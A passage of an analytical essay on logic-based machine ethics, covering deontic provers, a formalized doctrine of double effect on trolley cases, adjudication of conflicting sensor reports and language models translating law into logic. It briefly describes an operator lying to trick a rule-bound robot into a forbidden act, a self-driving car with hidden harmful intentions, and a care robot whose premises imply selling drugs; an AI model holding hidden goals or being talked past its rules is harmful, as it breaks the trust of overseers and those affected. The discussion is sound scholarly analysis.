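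Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg repeated the example with different tools in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014), and published a short version as *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015). They returned to standard deontic logic because they considered Horty's not essentially different, and translated the formulas into a language that their prover, Hyper, could process. They used Hyper to show that if O* is in force, every morally ideal world has the best outcome, and that the other codes do not guarantee this. This took 2.596 seconds, nearly all of it spent on translation, while a second program, Pellet, took 2.548 seconds.

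Standard deontic logic is enough here because each robot has a single action to perform or avoid, and the robot's name can be part of the sentence. Furbach and colleagues also don't need to assume that robots meet their obligations, because their conclusion is only about ideal worlds, where all obligations are met. This result confirms the logic of the example but doesn't show what an actual robot would do.

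### Adding beliefs and intentions

Many moral judgments depend on what an agent knew or intended, and the hospital formulas cannot express either. Bringsjord's group later developed the deontic cognitive event calculus, which combines a standard logic of events and their effects with operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and the two-place "ought". Each operator names an agent and a time, so a formula can state that a nurse knew at noon that the dose was wrong.

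Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, show why ordinary first-order logic is inadequate for representing what someone knows. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe, who is in fact the owner, is the killer. Ordinary logic lets "Moe" replace "the owner of the knife" because both refer to the same person. It then follows that the detective knows that Moe is the killer, which contradicts the original assumption.

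The group's prover, ShadowProver, avoids this by hiding the contents of such statements. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) describe the procedure in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*. ShadowProver replaces every statement about knowledge, belief and so on with a single opaque symbol and calls an ordinary prover, which cannot substitute "Moe" inside a symbol. If the ordinary prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies special rules to the original statements to derive new ones, and tries again. One of these rules concerns duty. In the 2017 version, an agent intends to fulfill an obligation if it has that obligation in some situation, believes that it does, and believes that it is in that situation.

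### Double effect on the trolley tracks

The group used the calculus to formalize the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about actions with both good and bad effects. Roughly, one may cause harm as a side effect of doing enough good, but not as a means to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord divide the doctrine into clauses, and give a formal condition for all but the last:

| Clause | What the program checks |
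|---|---|
| The action is not forbidden. | There is no proof that it is forbidden. |
| Its net good exceeds a set threshold. | There is a proof of this, counting effects up to a chosen time. |
| The agent intends only the good effects. | There is a proof that it intends at least one. |
| The agent intends none of the bad effects. | There is no proof that it intends one. |
| The bad effects are not a means to the good ones. | There is a proof of this. |
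| The agent would rather not have to act. | Nothing: the program leaves this out as too hard. |

The first row reverses the 2006 rule. Under that rule, a robot acts only on a proof of permission, so it has to stop when its code does not mention an action. Here, an unmentioned action passes the first test. The second test, on net good, then has to catch any harm the code's writers did not foresee, which it can do only if somebody has assigned that harm a negative value.

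The program decides whether one effect is a means to another by deleting every premise that mentions the things involved in the first effect. If the second effect no longer happens, the first was a means to it. Throwing a stone is a means to breaking a window because the window would not break without the stone.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the formalization on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot get out of the way. In the first, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing that person in front of it. Each death counts as −1, everything else as 0, and the threshold is 0.5, so killing one person to save two is a large enough gain. They added by hand a premise that the agent ought to save the two, and the rule about duty turns this obligation into an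 intention.

The two cases differ only in the test for means. The switched trolley would miss the other two people even if no one were on the side track, so the death there is a side effect and switching is allowed. Pushing fails this test and is not allowed, because nothing would stop the trolley without the person who is pushed. People tend to give the same verdicts in experiments.

The programs ran quickly. The scenarios had 39 and 38 premises, and simulating what happens with and without the action took between 0.59 and 1.12 seconds. ShadowProver checked the clauses on prohibition and intention in 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together. The test for means took 0.49 seconds for switching and 0.055 seconds for pushing.

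Two scenarios with known answers are a weak test, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of means "far from perfect". They worry about effects that share an object, such as hitting a window with a bat. A worse case arises if the switch works only because the person on the side track repaired it that morning, and the program's premises include this. Deleting every premise about that person also deletes the repair, so the switch fails and the two people die. The program would then class the person's death as a means and forbid switching, though the repair has nothing to do with why switching seemed acceptable.

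Applying the doctrine also requires access to the machine's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, and nobody could tell which one that was by watching them drive. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hope to check systems of any design, including neural networks, but concede that this is impossible for a complete black box. Someone could ask such a system what it intends, but would then be relying on it to answer honestly.

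### Sacrifices, guns and conflicting reports

The original doctrine cannot account for self-sacrifice, since someone who jumps in front of the trolley uses harm as a means. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a version that allows this if the agent knows that the harm falls only on itself. Compliance also depends on whether the agent *believes* that the action is not forbidden and does enough good, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs can comply.

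*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes guns that an AI locks unless using them is ethically permissible. In one simulation, ShadowProver took less than a second to prove that the AI must lock an attacker's gun. In another, it took three seconds to prove that the AI must not lock the gun of somebody who kills the attacker to save four police officers. The burden of proof here is closer to that of 2006, because once the AI has proved that shooting is forbidden, the gun stays locked unless the doctrine of double effect provides an exception.

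The main moral premise in these simulations is that it is forbidden to prevent other people from achieving their goals, unless double effect overrides this. The rationale is that killing people is wrong because it cuts them off from all their future goals. But the premise is much broader than that, and would forbid beating somebody at chess if they wanted to win, unless double effect excused it. The proofs about guns are still valid, but someone would have to narrow the premise before giving the system anything else to guard.

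Bringsjord has stayed with this approach, and Bringsjord's home page lists courses on logic-based AI and formal logic for 2025–26. The group has also worked on how to establish the facts that its proofs start from. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (2021), Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola consider artificial agents that sense their surroundings and report to an "adjudicator", which must use the reports to solve an ethical problem. The reports may conflict, so the adjudicator has to decide which ones to accept before it can prove that anything is permissible.

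## Are formal rules too brittle for open-ended settings?

The hospital and trolley examples are set in worlds small enough for their designers to describe completely. Critics doubt that formal ethics works anywhere else, and their three objections have different answers. They say that nobody can define a word like "harm" precisely enough, that one bad premise can ruin every proof, and that a robot will eventually meet cases its code does not cover.

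### Writing the rule down

Suppose a machine's code contains the rule "do not harm", and a surgeon is about to cut into a willing patient. Cutting people harms them, so the machine concludes that the surgeon may not operate. Olson uses this case against codes that list forbidden and required actions. Exceptions and conflicts call for further judgment, and people can't supply all of it in advance. (Olson's alternative, testing the surgeon's maxim, needs judgment too, since someone has to describe the maxim.)

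The obvious repair is an exception for consent, and nonmonotonic logics handle exceptions well. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic in which each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, this is obligatory" (or forbidden, or permitted), and a separate ranking determines which rule takes precedence when two conflict. A designer can write "cutting people is forbidden" and "cutting people who consent is permitted", and rank the second rule higher. To prove that the surgeon may operate, the prover must find a rule that permits it and show that every rule against it either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger one.

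If a rule allows surgery only with the patient's consent, a surgeon has to let an unconscious accident victim die. An exception for emergencies fixes that, but it gives the wrong answer when the victim is carrying a signed refusal of surgery. The logic makes it easy to add each exception without changing the earlier rules, but it doesn't help anyone think of the exceptions. In medicine, a designer can copy the many exceptions that lawyers and ethicists have already thought of. A designer working in a newer field would have to discover them from mistakes.

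### One rule and some soda cans

A robot with a complete ethical code must still be able to apply it. Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, imagines a robot whose only rule is that it is unethical to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The room contains several towers, and the red one belongs to someone who is away.

The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower of cans. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives through the cans, because nobody told it that driving into a tower destroys the tower. The designers can add this fact, but they would also have to cover cases where the red tower stands behind another one or a neighboring tower could topple onto it, and the list grows with everything the robot can do. If they added every case, the robot might spend so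 long working out consequences that it couldn't do its job. This is a version of the frame problem, the old difficulty of getting a machine to consider the effects that matter without going through all the others.

The operator can also lie. A robot that accepts whatever it hears will destroy the red tower if the operator claims that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. A robot that trusts its sensors over the operator will still destroy the tower if the operator claims that the owner has given it away. Briggs next imagines a robot that stops believing anyone who has given a forbidden order. The liar can then no longer trick it, but it also stops believing an honest user who forgot which tower was which. To tell the two apart, the robot would have to find out whether the operator knew the rule, knew what the order would do, and wanted it done anyway.

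The 2006 requirement that the robot prove an action is permitted would help with ignorance. The robot would have to prove that going straight leaves the red tower standing, so a gap in its knowledge would make it stop rather than crash, though it might stop very often. The requirement wouldn't help with lies, because the false claim about ownership is the premise the proof needs. But neither problem is unique to logic. Someone could also fool a human guard about who owns the cans, and Briggs describes these problems as longstanding ones for AI in general.

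### Principles in logic, facts from data

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, suggest keeping moral principles in logic and using machine learning to judge the facts. They don't want machines to learn the principles from human behavior, since what people do doesn't settle what they ought to do, and the data would include people's prejudices.

Their machine works with action plans of the form "for these reasons, do this". From a plan and a principle it derives a "test proposition", which must be true if the plan is ethical. One principle, close to Kant's universal law, requires the agent to be able to believe rationally that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way while the agent's own reasons still held.

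Suppose a thief wants a watch and can get away with stealing it. If everyone with these reasons stole, shops would install better security and the thief could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails. Similarly, suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren whenever it saves time, even when there is no emergency. If every ambulance driver did this, other drivers would probably start to ignore sirens. Researchers can investigate both predictions by asking shop owners or studying drivers. This improves on the Kantian proofs about false promises, where somebody had to add an implausible premise about trust by hand.

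The test propositions are not purely factual, though, because they are about what an agent can *rationally* believe. In another case, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver must brake. Braking is compatible with the other driver's plans because the car behind might stop in time, "even if this is improbable", while not braking is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans. But the pedestrian might jump clear, which is also improbable. Machine learning could estimate both probabilities, but somebody has to decide which improbable outcomes a rational driver may count on.

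McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, argues that the principles themselves allow too much. Kim and colleagues require an agent to pass the universal law test, choose the most beneficial ethical option, and not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. McDonald imagines a society where everyone agrees that, when a crash seems inevitable, a self-driving car may swerve into pedestrians if there are fewer of them than passengers. The policy passes all three tests, since everyone could follow it, it saves the most lives, and everyone has consented. McDonald thinks it is still wrong, because it treats the bystanders as a mere means of saving the passengers.

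Kant's formula of humanity forbids using people merely as means, and Bentzen and Lindner have formalized a version of it. But McDonald argues that applying it takes moral insight. A perfect object-recognition system could distinguish humans from everything else without being able to determine what makes someone a person, or when one person is merely using another.

The swerving car supports this in a way that McDonald probably did not intend. Swerving would save the passengers even if the road it swerved into were empty, so the pedestrians' deaths are a side effect and not a means by the test that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord applied to the trolley problems. Either that test or McDonald is wrong about the case, and more data about cars won't show which.

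McDonald also doubted that AI systems could imagine a world in which everyone steals watches, but any current language model can describe one. A model might also give a sensible answer if asked whether the pedestrians are a mere means. But the moral judgment would then come from the model, and the proof would take it as a premise.

### When the premises conflict

As with Chisholm's paradox, one contradiction among the premises lets a robot prove any action permissible. The contradiction can also come from the factual premises, since sensors and informants often give conflicting reports. For example, one hospital record may list a penicillin allergy that another rules out.

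In their 2021 work on adjudication, Bringsjord and colleagues avoid this problem by not treating reports as premises about the world. If a drone reports that someone is both inside a building and not inside it, the adjudicator records only that the drone believes this, which can be true of a faulty drone without contradiction.

The adjudicator then rates how strongly it should believe a claim:

- Level 1: at least one other agent believes the claim.
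- Level 2: it is also more reasonable to believe the claim than to suspend judgment.
- Level 3: it is also more reasonable to believe the claim than to believe its opposite.
- Level 4: every agent believes the claim.

"More reasonable" roughly means that more agents take that view. In the group's example, a military squad must decide whether to destroy a former hospital where terrorists may be preparing an attack. The doctrine of double effect allows the squad to destroy it only if doing so does enough good, which here requires that the building contain attackers and no civilians. The last column gives the adjudicator's belief that destroying the building would *not* do enough good.

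| Latest report | Would it do enough good? | Strength of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone: nobody is inside. | no | 3 |
| Faulty low-altitude drone: someone is inside and not inside. | undecided | 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar: two people are assembling a weapon. | yes | 1 |
| Low-altitude drone, now repaired: they are civilians with a car engine. | no | 3 |

The adjudicator therefore refuses to approve the attack. This is the right answer, but the reasoning is shaky. One problem is that the strength of 2 doesn't follow from the definitions. No agent believes "yes" at that point, so "no" meets the extra condition for level 3 if it meets the conditions for level 2.

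More seriously, the two agents that support "no" contradict each other. The high-altitude drone reports an empty building, and the other agent reports civilians. The radar also detected people, so the drone is almost certainly wrong, and without it the count is one against one. The squad should still hold its fire, because double effect requires a proof that the attack does enough good, and a tie doesn't provide one. Bringsjord and colleagues say that their adjudicator should weigh the agents' arguments as well as their conclusions. That would help, but the four levels depend only on how many agents believe a claim.

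The group had implemented only part of this example. It also assumed that the drones could turn what they sensed into formulas, though the group considered human-level perception in robots close to science fiction at the time.

### Ethics in the operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, warn that ethical controls are brittle in another way if they are just one program among many, because thieves can delete them and other programs can bypass them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would put an "ethical substrate" in the operating system, between the robot's sensors and motors and all its higher-level programs. The substrate would have to approve every plan and, ideally, every new piece of software.

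They illustrate this with a care robot whose owners install a module for empathy. Its premises, slightly simplified, come from several places:

| Premise | Source |
|---|---|
| The robot ought to take care of the patient's needs. | empathy module |
| The patient needs money. | information-gathering module |
| The robot has no legal way to get money. | information-gathering module |
| Taking care of someone who needs money means giving them money, and one has to have money to give it. | robot's general knowledge |
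| To have money, the robot must sell drugs or do something legal. | robot's general knowledge |
| Selling drugs is illegal. | robot's general knowledge |
| The robot must not do anything illegal. | robot's designers |

Each module passes a check on its own, but together the premises imply that the robot ought to sell drugs and that it must not. The theorem prover SNARK found the contradiction.

Here the contradiction is useful, because the system can detect it before the robot acts. The system can then reject the new module or look for the smallest change that makes the premises consistent. But dropping the duty to take care of the patient's needs and dropping the ban on illegal acts each count as one change, so the system cannot choose between them by counting. Somebody has to rank the premises morally, just as they would have to rank Powers's maxims.

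The group's own robot did not meet this standard in 2015, because it used its ethical reasoning only when a situation seemed ethically charged. An order to go straight does not seem so to anyone who doesn't already know about the cans. The substrate also would not stop thieves who can replace the whole operating system, though it would make their job harder.

### Robots without a floor plan

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues expected speed to be a problem. Proofs tend to take longer in more expressive logics, and moral reasoning requires a very expressive one. Even Asimov's First Law requires a richer logic than their hospital example. But they did not expect any ethical code to be very large. They estimated that the code, the general truths and the description of the robot's workplace would total no more than four million formulas. They argued that computers could already reason quickly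 enough over sets of about that size, once the designers knew the domain.

A hospital ward is a domain in this sense. A general-purpose agent that answers email, writes software and buys things for its users does not have one, because its users can bring it almost anything. Its designers also cannot label each basic action as permitted or forbidden, as the group expected for hospital robots. Its basic actions are things like sending a message or running a command, and whether these are harmless depends on the message or command. If the agent had to prove every action permissible, it would spend much of its time waiting for its overseers.

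Bringsjord and colleagues admitted that their approach would not work for every robot in every environment, but thought it unfair to demand that it should. They wrote that the approach is "impotent" if people cannot formulate an ethical code for the robot. They strongly recommended that nobody build robots for life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can express the governing principles in clear English.

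This advice is sensible but quite restrictive for general-purpose agents. One way to follow it is to let the agent do most things freely and require proofs only for a few dangerous actions, as with the gun that locks itself. This works when the dangerous step is easy to recognize, like firing a gun, but less well for the care robot, whose plan to sell drugs started from a duty to look after a patient.

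### What language models change

Bringsjord and colleagues used formal logic partly because machines could not work directly with natural language, and they expected this limitation to last for the foreseeable future. An engineer could not give a robot Asimov's laws in English and tell it to obey them. Engineers can now do this, and language models can also translate the laws into logic.

According to Horner and colleagues, an experienced coder can formalize only four or five pages of law a day by hand, so a thousand pages would take at least 200 working days. They had several language models formalize part of an Australian telecommunications code on handling complaints, and found the results promising when compared with an expert's version.

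In one case, the model correctly listed four conditions under which a company may close a complaint, but left out the rule that the company must otherwise keep it open. Each formula was right, but together they forbade nothing. A machine that may do whatever its code does not forbid could therefore close every complaint immediately. One that needs a proof of permission would still behave properly, because it could close a complaint only under one of the four conditions.

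Language models can also reason about duties directly. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 640 short inferences about obligation and permission. The best, GPT-4o, got 84% right without examples and 97% with one example of each pattern. It had trouble inferring that something obligatory is permitted, a basic step in standard deontic logic. But one of these inferences was from "You must take care of your health" to "You *can choose* to take care of your health", which GPT-4o reasonably rejected.

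More worryingly, GPT-4o did worse when the sentences conflicted with common sense, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Without examples, it got 94% right on ordinary content and 72% on content like this. A theorem prover would treat both the same, which matters if an ethical code contains a rule that most people find surprising.

Real codes are longer than these test items. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems about US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. The models could either answer directly or translate the rules and facts into a program in Prolog, a logic-based language, and run it to get the answer. On sets of especially hard problems, the best result for tax calculations was 44% correct. For housing law, no model reached 47 out of 100 on a score that combines accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases.

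Writing a program helped models with some tasks but not others. On the hard baggage problems, OpenAI's o3 got 38% right when it answered directly and 91% when it wrote programs after seeing examples. On yes-or-no tax questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 out of 100 answering directly and at most 44 writing programs. These figures are imprecise because the hard sets are small, with only 35 tax calculations. Today's best models are newer and would probably do better.

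The kind of error matters more than the exact scores. Dou and colleagues counted programs that did not run as abstentions, and a robot could stop and ask for help when this happened. But many programs ran and gave the wrong answer. A robot acting on one of these would have a valid derivation from a mistranslated rule, so a proof checker would not detect the error.

Someone therefore has to compare the formulas with the original rules. Dou and colleagues also used a language model to generate the reference programs for their benchmark, and kept only those that ran and gave the known correct answer. This is a reasonable filter, although a bad translation can easily get a yes-or-no question right by luck. A hospital formalizing its own ethical code could run the same check only on cases its staff had already decided.
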